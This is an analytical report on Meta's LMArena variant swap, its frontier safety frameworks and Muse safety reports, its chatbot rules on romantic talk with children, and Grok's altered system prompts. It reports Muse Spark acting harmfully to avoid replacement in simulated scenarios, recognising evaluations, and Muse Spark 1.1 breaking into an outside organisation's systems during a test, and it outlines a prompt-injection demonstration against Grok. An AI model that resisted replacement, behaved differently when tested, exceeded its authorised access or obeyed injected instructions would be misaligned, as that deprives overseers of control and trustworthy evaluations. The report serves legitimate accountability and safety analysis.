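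The rebuttal also distinguishes chance from real differences in quality, which the 100-point figure obscures. Variants usually differ in quality, and a developer that uses LMArena to find its best one and then releases it has not cheated anybody. This defence fails for Maverick because Meta released a different model from the one it had entered. Chance also cannot explain much of the fall to 32nd. Private testing might have added 10 or 20 points to Maverick's score, but the gap was probably over 100, so most of it must have come from real differences between the two versions.

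Private testing can also do harm more slowly, by teaching developers what LMArena's voters like. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different amounts of LMArena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from LMArena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. This limits what the experiment proves about scores on the live site, though Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard and LMArena rankings are very closely correlated.

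### Who could test privately

LMArena rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. Private testing was publicly known by then, because LMArena (2025) had reported more than 300 pre-release evaluations in a celebratory post. LMArena also said it had helped the AI company Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

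Several of the critics worked at Cohere and had entered their own models on LMArena. They disclosed this and said their study grew out of frustration with how rarely the site showed one of those models to voters. This conflict of interest is a reason to check their claims, but LMArena's reply did not dispute the count of 27 Meta variants.

The reply also weakened LMArena's case in two places. LMArena promised to state explicitly in future that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing rules were less clear than it claimed. It also said it had always published results only for publicly available models, but weeks earlier it had listed the experimental Maverick, which was not publicly available.

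In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, found LMArena's first response disappointing because it ignored the problem of companies picking their best result. Willison wanted a note beside each top-ranked model listing how many variants its maker had tried and all their scores. Readers could then tell whether the company had a family of strong models or a single lucky or specially tuned one.

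### Did Meta intend to mislead?

Meta disclosed the difference in the same sentence as the score. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, used identical wording in a launch post that Willison reproduced. The name of the LMArena entry also ended in "Experimental". Calling the disclosure small print is slightly unfair about where Meta put it.

Meta did not tell readers that they could not download the version that had scored 1417. It also cited the score as evidence of Maverick's "best-in-class performance to cost ratio", which paired one model's performance with another's cost. Only a reader who knew the field well could have noticed. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called this "sneaky" and the results "fake". "Fake" goes too far, since real people had cast the votes, but using the results to promote the released model was misleading.

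LMArena put most of the blame on Meta. In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted, it said that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It added that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena promised to update its rules to prevent further confusion. The statement implies that the old rules left room for interpretation. LMArena could also have asked Meta before listing the model whether the public would get the same version.

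Some critics went further and alleged that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets, the questions benchmarks use to measure a model. A model that has seen the answers can score well without being able to solve similar problems. Al-Dahle denied it, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality users reported to early problems at the companies hosting the models, which he said would take several days to fix. This could plausibly explain some complaints, but not why the experimental version behaved differently, since that was a separate model.

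In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* has a fuller version, in which he said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". He also said the episode left Mark Zuckerberg "really upset" and without confidence in the people involved. Meta reorganised its AI work within months of the launch.

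LeCun's remarks are consistent with Al-Dahle's denial, because LeCun alleged that Meta used different models for different benchmarks, not that it trained on the test questions. For LMArena, LeCun confirmed what Meta's announcement already showed. LeCun added a motive, "to give better results", and used the plural "benchmarks", which suggests that Meta may have swapped models on other tests too, though the published quotations name none. LeCun was leaving to start a company and was openly critical of Meta's AI operation, and it is unclear how closely LeCun had followed the Llama 4 tests. Still, it would be odd for a chief scientist to invent an embarrassing story about a former employer's flagship model, and the best-documented part of the story, the use of a different model on LMArena, is true.

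There is stronger evidence that Meta deliberately presented its results in a favorable way than that it set out to deceive. Meta tuned a model for LMArena's voters, knew it was releasing a different one, and chose to advertise the better score. But it labelled the entry, which a company trying to conceal the swap would be unlikely to do.

### What LMArena changed

LMArena tightened its rules slowly. A mid-2025 version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy* restricted the leaderboard to publicly available models and committed LMArena to releasing all the votes behind it, but did not require developers to confirm that the tested and released models were the same.

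Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, now requires a developer that wants a public score before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, LMArena removes it from the leaderboard until it can test the model again. Scores that include votes from private testing stay marked as preliminary until enough new votes come in. These rules address both the switch that Meta made and much of the statistical problem.

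The April 2026 rules still let developers choose a system prompt for a public model on the site. Developers could therefore make the tested model chattier than the one customers get without changing the model itself. The current rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer include the sentence that let developers choose the prompt. But developers may still test several private variants, and the rules do not require anyone to publish how many were tested or how they scored, so Willison's request remains largely unmet.

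### Is this a safety lapse?

There is a good case that the leaderboard controversy was not a safety lapse. Nobody has shown that Maverick's ranking hurt anyone. A business that chose the model because of its score might have ended up with a worse chatbot, but it could download and test the model before relying on it. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey, treats the 1417 score as a marketing claim and separates it from the results in Llama 4's model card. Counting every flattering advertisement as a safety lapse would make the term meaningless.

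Safety reports depend on the same kind of evidence. The developer chooses which version of a model to test, runs most of the tests itself and decides which results to publish. A company could test a version trained to refuse dangerous requests and release one that refuses less often. It could also run a test of hacking skill many times and report only the lowest score. By the same arithmetic as for the 27 variants, reporting the lowest of 27 scores would make the model look about two standard errors less dangerous than it was. There is no evidence that Meta did either with its safety tests, and the staff who ran those tests may have had nothing to do with the LMArena entry.

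Outsiders caught the Maverick switch within days because Meta had released the model's weights and LMArena could have voters rate the released version. They would find it much harder to check a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Developers often keep the questions secret, and grading the answers can require specialists. If a model runs only on its maker's servers, outsiders may not even be able to tell which version the company tested.

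Meta had also signed the Seoul commitments, which list public reporting of a model's capabilities among their best practices. A score from an unreleased model is poor evidence of what the released one can do, but the case for a breach is weak because Meta published plenty of other results for the released Maverick. The episode is better seen as a failure of honest reporting and a reason to want outside confirmation of Meta's safety results.

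The two kinds of claim are also becoming harder to separate on LMArena. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, on 8 October 2026 the site introduced an Alignment Index, which ranks models on failures such as taking unauthorised actions or deceptively reporting a task as complete. If a developer entered a specially tuned model in that index and released a different one, it would directly mislead its customers about safety.

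## Meta's safety reports from Llama 4 to Muse

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its model card had a short section on severe risks and gave no test scores for them. A year later, Meta published more than 150 pages on the safety of Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI lab. The new report is a large improvement, but it came out 20 days after the model, and Meta had rewritten the rules it was based on the day before the model launched.

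### Llama 4's model card

Meta named three critical risk areas in the card: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; child safety; and cyberattacks. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policy documents, reproduces a passage in which Meta describes regular adversarial testing and early work with subject experts. Meta concluded that Llama 4 would not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks, but it described its weapons tests without stating a similar conclusion. It did not say in the card how well the model had done in its tests for severe risks.

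This matters more for an open-weight model, because Meta could not recall Llama 4 or see what people did with their copies. In another passage that ConductAtlas reproduces, Meta told developers to do their own safety testing before deploying an application. That is sensible advice for a company building a customer-service bot, but someone who wants a weapon will ignore it, and can also leave out Meta's optional filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. The most useful test would therefore have measured what Llama 4 could do after that kind of retraining, and Meta published no such result.

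The added danger was probably small, since Llama 4 was not among the strongest models of its time and outsiders could test it. But readers had to infer this from general benchmarks.

Meta also left out how much computing it had used. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, a university research centre's scoring of Meta's disclosures about Llama 4, Meta earned 7 of the first 27 points, which cover training data and computing. It gave the hours its chips had run but not the number of operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* gives Scout 17 billion active parameters and about 40 trillion training tokens, so:

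6 × (1.7 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 4% of the threshold in California's SB 53. Even under today's law, Meta could probably release a similar model without a transparency report.

### What Meta's 2025 framework required

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, two months before Llama 4. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta's staff were to work out how an attacker might use a model, test whether the model had the abilities each scenario required, and assign it to one of three risk levels. The tests could include automated evaluations, adversarial testing and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

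The Llama 4 card covered part of this process. Meta described attack scenarios and tests for cyberattacks, but reported no uplift study and did not disclose the risk level it had assigned. Readers can infer "moderate", because Meta had said it would not release a model rated "high".

It would be hard to prove that Meta broke its own policy. The 2025 framework did not require a public report on each model. It also defined frontier AI as models that "exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", which allowed Meta to exempt itself if it trailed its rivals. Llama 4 did not meet that definition, although Meta's advertising implied that it did.

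### A new lab and a new framework

In mid-2025 Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs and made Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI, its chief AI officer. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said the team then spent nine months rebuilding its AI technology from scratch. The result, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. Meta did not release the weights, and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the release as a clean break from Llama.

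The day before, Meta had replaced its old policy with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose change log sets out the differences.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those exceeding the most advanced models | Those likely to exceed Meta's own models or the most advanced ones in a risk area, those matching a model already found dangerous, or those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations |
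| Main test of danger | Would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario | Would "substantially contribute to" one |
| Response to "critical" risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| Response to "high" risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Risk areas | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |

Meta also promised a public "preparedness report" for every frontier release.

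The new policy counts models as dangerous more readily but is less strict about what Meta must do about them. The change log shows that outsiders had one day to examine the new rules before Meta relied on them. The timing looks bad because Meta rated Muse Spark "high" risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, a rating that would have meant "Do not release" under the old policy. But the change log does not show that Meta loosened the policy to release Muse Spark. The old policy also let Meta reduce a model's risk with safeguards, and Muse Spark might not have met the old definition of "high".

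### The Muse Spark report

In a post about the new framework, Meta promised reports that would include "where our evaluations fell short". The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* followed on 28 April. Meta's framework requires publication only "in a timely manner", but California's SB 53 requires a transparency report by deployment. If Muse Spark exceeds the law's computing threshold, Meta's compliance depends on whether the material it published at launch contained enough information.

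The most serious finding is that Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark without safeguards would substantially help an attacker seeking biological weapons. The model scored well above human experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta added refusals and monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, then rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower".

Meta also compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models on the practical obstacles to an attack. The best of them did about as well, scoring 56.3% on biological threats, where Muse Spark scored 50.0%, and 53.3% on chemical threats, where Muse Spark scored 66.7%. Some of the dangerous ability was therefore already free to download, which makes Muse Spark's release look less reckless. The result also makes thin safety reports for open-weight models harder to excuse.

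| Test (%) | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused dangerous biology requests (higher is safer) | 98.0 | 75.4 | 95.4 | 59.2 |
| Stayed honest under pressure (higher is safer) | 89.1 | 90.3 | 83.4 | 44.1 |
| Gave in to persistent attempts to bypass safeguards | 44.6 | 37.6 | 31.7 | 81.7 |
| Carried out harmful multi-step tasks | 26.0 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 21.6 |
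| Acted harmfully in "agentic misalignment" scenarios | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |

The comparison in the first row favours Meta. Meta tested refusals on its finished product, with all the added protections, but tested its rivals' models through developer interfaces, without the extra protections in their apps. Meta disclosed this, as it had disclosed the experimental Maverick's label, but a reader who looks only at the scorecard could miss it.

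If a model solves at least 75% of any category of simple hacking challenges within ten attempts, the framework requires Meta to treat its cybersecurity risk as "high" until Meta has run harder tests. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of one standard set on the first attempt, so it probably reached the 75% threshold within ten. It solved none of the ten realistic scenarios in one of the harder tests, which supports Meta's "moderate or lower" rating.

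The last row of the table is more troubling. It shows how often models took harmful actions in simulated situations, for example to avoid being replaced. The framework gives 50% as an example of the highest acceptable rate, and Muse Spark came within 2.3 percentage points of it, while two rivals scored zero. A limit that permits harmful behaviour in half of all trials is very loose, although Meta applies it only to models above a certain level of ability, and there is no evidence that it chose 50% with Muse Spark in mind.

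Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any model it had previously examined. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In Meta's own checks, 19.8% of Muse Spark's samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% from internal ones included a stated suspicion that it was being tested. Meta found signs that this awareness had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the launch decision. This is fairly reassuring, but Meta acknowledges that behavioural tests alone cannot rule out the possibility that a model is sophisticated enough to make its results look credible.

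Other outsiders had narrower roles. An external team found a handful of ways around the safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them before launch. Gray Swan, a security company, found Muse Spark more vulnerable to prompt injection than the other models it evaluated. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* describes a test that university researchers built with Scale AI, in which Meta had bought a 49% stake in 2025. Meta's own scientists ran the test, so it does not count as external testing.

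The report's biggest gap is its coverage of everyday harms. Meta tested its assistant against its content-safety policies but published no figures. Llama 4's model card at least listed child safety among the critical risks, while the new framework covers only catastrophes.

### Later Muse models and the missing specification

Meta continued to publish safety reports. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 3 June, covers a version that coordinates several agents and reasons for longer. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* appeared on 9 July, the same day as the model. Less than a month later, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an outside organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test, which prompted a letter of questions from US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026).

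On 10 August Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a distillation of Muse, meaning that Meta trained it on a larger model's outputs. According to Verdict, Meta said it had assessed Glimmer for open-weight release under its framework. Glimmer is a harder test of the policy than Muse Spark was, because the framework requires additional training to probe a model's abilities before an open release. Meta had left hostile retraining out of the Muse Spark tests because users could not get the weights.

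Meta released its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October. *Muse Wonder* (2026), the launch announcement, linked to a report on Meta's evaluations, so this time readers did not have to wait for one. The announcement calls it a model card rather than a Safety & Preparedness Report. Whatever the title, Meta's framework requires the report for a frontier model trained from scratch to include risk ratings, test results, safeguards and the reasons for release.

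Muse Wonder also needs more testing than Muse Spark did. Meta had tested Muse Spark for use inside its own assistant, postponed a full assessment of whether it could help experts develop novel biological weapons, and treated the poor results on agent tasks as a baseline for future products. Both issues are now pressing because Muse Wonder is available to outside developers and works as an agent. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that Meta had set out protections for such uses.

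In April, Meta promised to publish a specification of how its models should behave, including whether they accept being shut down, and then report how well each model followed it. Meta set no deadline, and it is unclear whether it has published the specification. Meta judged Muse Spark against an internal specification, and outsiders can't tell whether Meta set the right standard until a public version exists.

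### Remaining criticisms

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, credits Meta with more detailed work on identifying risks and moves the company from sixth place to fourth. It also urges Meta to make its thresholds measurable. That criticism is partly out of date for cyberattacks, where Meta has a numerical trigger. It is fairer for chemical and biological weapons, where Meta's framework gives example targets for refusals but no score at which a model becomes "high" risk. That rating depends on Meta's judgement of what counts as a substantial contribution.

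The institute's call for an auditing mechanism is stronger. Meta consults outside experts "where appropriate", but its own staff and board oversee the framework. The chief AI officer leads model development, supervises the director responsible for risk and approves deployment. Employees can report violations confidentially, but the reports go to these two executives and an internal oversight team. The institute also criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which could discourage staff from speaking publicly.

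Meta is also one of four companies the institute accuses of weakening or abandoning pledges to pause. Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations". It still promises to continue developing a "critical" model only if safeguards bring the risk down, so it keeps some commitment to pause, but Meta decides when the safeguards are good enough. It also promises to protect such a model's weights from theft only as far as is "commercially practicable", a qualification it does not attach to the less dangerous "high" level.

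### Why Meta's reporting improved

Meta's ownership and Zuckerberg's control did not change between Llama 4 and Muse, so neither can explain the improvement. New law is the best-supported explanation. Meta's new computing threshold is almost the same as the one in California's SB 53, and both count the operations used in fine-tuning. The framework's protection for employees who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" closely follows the California law's wording. Its rules for reviewing the framework's adequacy and Meta's adherence to it resemble those in the EU code, which Meta refused to sign. The Future of Life Institute notes that several developers expanded their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

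The evidence that new leadership changed Meta's safety reports is circumstantial. Wang's lab produced the reports, and the framework, unlike its 2025 version, names the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk as responsible. But the new leaders and the new laws arrived within months of each other, and no public account from inside Meta separates their effects.

Closed weights probably made Muse Spark easier to approve, because Meta could rely on monitoring and users could not train away the model's refusals. They do not explain why Meta published more. The model's abilities may also have mattered. Once Meta had rated Muse Spark "high" risk, its own policy required evidence that the safeguards worked. Meta had released Llama 4 without publicly assigning it a risk level.

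## Meta's chatbot rules on romantic talk with children

Meta's safety reports deal mainly with catastrophes. The company kept its rules on what a chatbot could say to a child in a separate, confidential document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". In August 2025, Reuters revealed that the document allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passage a mistake and removed it. In a child-safety case, a New Mexico jury later imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for misleading people about its social platforms. The penalty did not concern its chatbots.

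### What the standards allowed

The standards run to more than 200 pages and cover the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carries the full Reuters story. The standards allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children and comment on a child's attractiveness, with one example involving an eight-year-old. The standards prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Reuters did not report an equivalent limit for older teenagers, although the document may contain one.

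According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibit sexualising children. The passage looks more like bad judgement than a drafting slip, because the drafters had written several examples and drawn a line at age 13, so somebody had thought about the question. Still, a stray line can survive in a document of that length, and the approvals don't prove that every approver read the passage.

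Meta removed the passages only after Reuters asked about them. Stone said the company had not revised other passages Reuters had raised, and Meta declined to share the updated document. The standards had also allowed Meta AI to write an argument that one race is less intelligent than another, and to make up damaging claims about public figures if it labelled the claims untrue.

### How written rules shape a chatbot

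Meta wrote the standards for the staff and contractors who build and train its models. In this kind of work, a reviewer typically reads a user's message and one or more possible replies, then rates the replies against the rules. Engineers use these ratings to adjust the model so that it produces more replies like the ones reviewers approved. Testers may also use the rules to decide whether the finished chatbot passes.

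If the rules list a romantic reply to a child as acceptable, reviewers have no reason to mark it down, training doesn't discourage it, and testers count it as a pass. The model has learned romantic dialogue from its training text, and a user's message can be enough to bring it out. According to the document, acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", but that caveat offers little protection when a user is pushing the chatbot towards the limit of what the rules allow.

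Smith (2025) reported that contractors reviewed people's conversations with Meta's chatbots to improve its AI, and that Meta hired some of these contractors through Outlier, which Scale AI owns. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* describes the rules that contractors were reportedly using by September 2025. The rules sorted content into "acceptable" and "unacceptable". They prohibited romantic role play if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one, but still allowed chatbots to discuss abuse as a subject.

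There is evidence that the chatbots behaved this way. In April 2025, four months before the standards became public, the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role play with users of any age. Some of this went well beyond what the standards allowed, so the permissive passages cannot fully explain the behavior. Stone admitted that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently, a problem that rewriting the standards would not fix.

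Willison (2025) called documents like Meta's leaked chatbot standards some of the best available evidence of how a chatbot is likely to behave, and wanted AI companies to publish more about the decisions in them. Meta had named child safety as a critical risk in Llama 4's model card, but parents could not see what Meta allowed its chatbots to say to children until somebody leaked the standards.

### Official inquiries and Meta's new limits

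Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee on crime, opened an investigation on 15 August 2025. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Hawley (2025) demanded every version of the standards by 19 September, along with a list of the products they governed, reports of incidents involving minors, and records of who had decided to change the rules and why. He also asked how long the rules had been in effect.

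Democratic senator Ed Markey wrote to Meta in September, renewing an earlier call to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether. He pointed out that Meta had repeatedly used children in its hypothetical examples, even though it supposedly bars them from its platforms.

The same month, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. The companies included Meta, Google's parent Alphabet, and xAI. FTC (2025) describes the inquiry as a study without a specific law enforcement purpose, so the agency was not accusing the companies of breaking the law. It also asked how they develop and approve chatbot characters, and how they "monetize user engagement".

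Soon after the Reuters story, Meta changed its chatbots to block romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers. Spokesperson Stephanie Otway admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new limits "interim changes", according to The Decoder (2025). In October, Meta previewed controls that would let parents turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, which are chatbots with their own personas.

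On 23 January 2026, before those controls were available, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters in all its apps until it had built a new version for them, according to Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026). The New Mexico trial began ten days later. Meta's lawyers were trying to keep testimony about chatbots out of that trial, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026). The timing suggests that legal pressure contributed to the decision, but Meta presented the suspension as a step towards a better product.

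Teenagers could still use the Meta AI assistant. *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in July that Meta had introduced alerts for parents whose children discuss suicide or self-harm with the assistant. In October, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) described a feature that shows parents the topics their children raise but not the conversations. This protects teenagers' privacy, but a list of topics may not reveal that a chatbot's replies have become romantic.

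### What the $375 million was for

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, before the company released its AI companions in early 2024. The state alleged that Meta had deceived the public about the dangers of Facebook and Instagram, and that its platforms were a public nuisance, a legal term for an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares.

Late in the case, on 7 November 2025, the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, persuaded the judge to make Meta hand over chatbot records. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that Meta had argued that chatbots were outside the scope of the case and that it could not produce the records in time.

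The jury reached its verdict on 24 March 2026. It found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience, Fortune (2026) reported. The accusations concerned what Meta knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and their effects on children's mental health. According to Quartz, the jurors found 37,500 violations of each of two legal provisions and applied the maximum penalty to every one:

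2 × 37,500 × $5,000 = $375 million

Judge Bryan Biedscheid told jurors to count violations by deciding how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used "the platform" because Meta had not properly informed them of its risks, or would not have used it if Meta had. He wrote in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) that the evidence in the jury trial focused on Meta's platforms and its statements about them. The state sought about $2 billion, based on 208,000 monthly teenage users.

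The judgment does not attribute any of the penalty to chatbots or to the Content Risk Standards. The state's summary, the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), does not mention chatbots among its main allegations either. The verdict is evidence that Meta misled people about dangers to children on its social networks, not a finding that its chatbot rules were illegal.

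### The judge's order on chatbots

Biedscheid decided the nuisance claim himself, after a second trial in May. On 6 August he ruled against Meta and ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund for mental health treatment and other remedies. The money is meant to repair continuing harm, although PBS (2026) called it a fine. The jury's $375 million, by contrast, was a penalty for past conduct. Most of the judge's findings also concern the social platforms, including their notifications and the recommendation of teenagers' accounts to adults.

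This second ruling does cover chatbots. Biedscheid found that harmful engagement on Meta's platforms included sexualised interactions with its chatbots, citing an expert's testimony about how adults and adolescents could misuse them. He ordered Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults in the state from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with minors.

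Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that some of the judge's measures match changes Meta had already made. The chatbot order partly matches one of them, since Meta had said a year earlier that it was blocking romantic conversations with teenagers. But Meta could reverse a voluntary policy at any time, while the order would bind it for five years. The order applies only in New Mexico, and Meta has said it will appeal. If Meta posts a bond, time spent on the appeal will not count toward the five years.

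Biedscheid sharply criticised Meta's defence. He wrote that Meta had spent much of both trials describing how often teenagers get around its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that they did not use chatbots as instructed. He concluded that Meta should have expected the misuse. Internal messages support his conclusion, because Meta's safety staff had warned about romantic chatbots in early 2024.

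### The evidence on Zuckerberg's role

The state included those messages in a court filing that became public on 26 January 2026. The state alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations and refused to impose reasonable limits on chatbots. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the main documents, none of which Zuckerberg wrote.

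| Date | Document | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Messages between two senior safety officials | They opposed letting adults create romantic characters under 18 |
| February 2024 | Message from an employee whose name the filing conceals | Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for younger teenagers at least, and adults' romances with under-18 characters |
| 20 February 2024 | Summary of a meeting | Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to allow adults racier conversations |
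| March 2024 | Messages between two employees | Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls, and staff were working on romance chatbots that under-18s could use |

Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking documents". He said even those documents showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not have access to explicit chatbots and that adults should not be able to create under-18 characters for romance. The February message supports Stone on both points. Zuckerberg apparently agreed with the safety officials on the second point, which the Reuters headline obscures.

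The record is worse for Zuckerberg on parental controls. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the AI team had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Stone's quoted reply does not address this. The message is a second-hand account of Zuckerberg's decision, which the team's leaders could have exaggerated or misunderstood. But it is consistent with Meta not previewing such controls until October 2025.

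As Reuters describes them, these documents concern which products Meta would build and who could use them, and none connects Zuckerberg to the passage in the Content Risk Standards about romantic talk with children. One could reasonably infer that those who drafted the standards knew their chief executive wanted looser rules, but supporting that inference would require evidence of when they wrote the passage and on whose instructions. Hawley had asked Meta for that kind of evidence. Biedscheid made no finding about Zuckerberg's part in the chatbot rules.

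### Did Meta want people to spend more time on its apps?

Meta sells advertising, so it has an interest in keeping people on its apps. Court documents show that it designed its social networks to do this. In an internal presentation from May 2020, staff linked fewer notifications to fewer visits and less time spent on the apps. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that Meta had designed features to maximise engagement and that these features harmed teenagers.

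No such document has surfaced for the chatbot rules. The February 2024 meeting summary instead attributes the loosening to "general principles of choice and non-censorship". A company might leave a commercial motive out of such a summary, but the stated reason is also plausible. According to The Decoder's article on the leak, Meta was also responding to complaints about "woke AI" and had hired a right-wing activist. A general dislike of restrictions would explain the permissive rules on both race and romance, but a wish to increase the time users spend would better explain the romance rules.

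The best evidence for a commercial motive is an email from Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy. Clegg worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the AI companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products "to be known for" that. So at least one senior executive expected romantic chatbots to be popular with teenagers. But Clegg was warning against the plan, and the email does not show that anyone approved it in order to increase use. The FTC's question about monetising engagement is not evidence of a motive either, because the agency asked all seven companies the same question.

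Without internal targets for the companion team, the link to advertising revenue remains an inference from how Meta runs its other products. Such targets would be much stronger evidence, especially if they measured time spent or how often users came back. The link to Meta's management is better documented. According to employees, Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, set the direction for its AI companions and overruled staff who wanted to let parents turn them off.

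## Grok's altered instructions and antisemitic posts

xAI can change how its chatbot, Grok, behaves by editing the system prompt. This is much faster than Meta's process, in which chatbot rules reached users through reviewers' ratings and training. In February, May and July 2025, changes to Grok's instructions produced replies that xAI then had to disown. In the worst episode, in July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and insulted Jews in public posts on X for much of a day. xAI apologised and blamed outdated instructions. Those instructions probably triggered the posts, but they don't fully explain why the model produced them so easily.

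### How Grok replies on X

Grok is available as an ordinary chatbot and as an account on the social network X. To get a reply on X, a user tags @grok in a post, often with a short question such as "is this real?". xAI's software gathers that post and the rest of the thread, and Grok may also search X and the web for related material. The model receives all this text with the system prompt and writes its reply by repeatedly predicting the next word. The reply appears as a public post on X without an employee reading it first. These posts are often under 450 characters, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025).

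Much of the model's input therefore comes from strangers, which leaves it open to prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *10 posts tagged “xai”*, describes a harmless demonstration from February 2025, in which an X user, Fabian Stelzer, posted a made-up word along with instructions in an unusual script. When someone gave Grok the word, it replied with a haiku praising an AI product, as the post had instructed. Someone with worse intentions could have used the same method to plant a harmful message.

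Grok's mistakes also reach more people on X than they would in a private chat. Anyone reading the thread can see a bad reply, and people can tag Grok again to push it further in the same direction.

### The changes of February and May 2025

In February, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and had it display its reasoning. They found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, confirmed that an employee had added it. He wrote that the employee had come from OpenAI, had not fully absorbed xAI's culture and had thought the change would help. He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

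Babuschkin also wrote that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do. This openness helped users catch the problem. But by his account, the employee had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation, so one person could change what Grok told the public about xAI's owner.

On 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that Musk had promoted. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* (2025) mentions such replies to a video of a cat drinking water and a question about SpongeBob SquarePants. The altered prompt made Grok raise the subject but did not fully control what it wrote. When one user asked about a baseball pitcher's pay, Grok replied without mentioning baseball and said that South African courts had called the genocide narrative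 "imagined".

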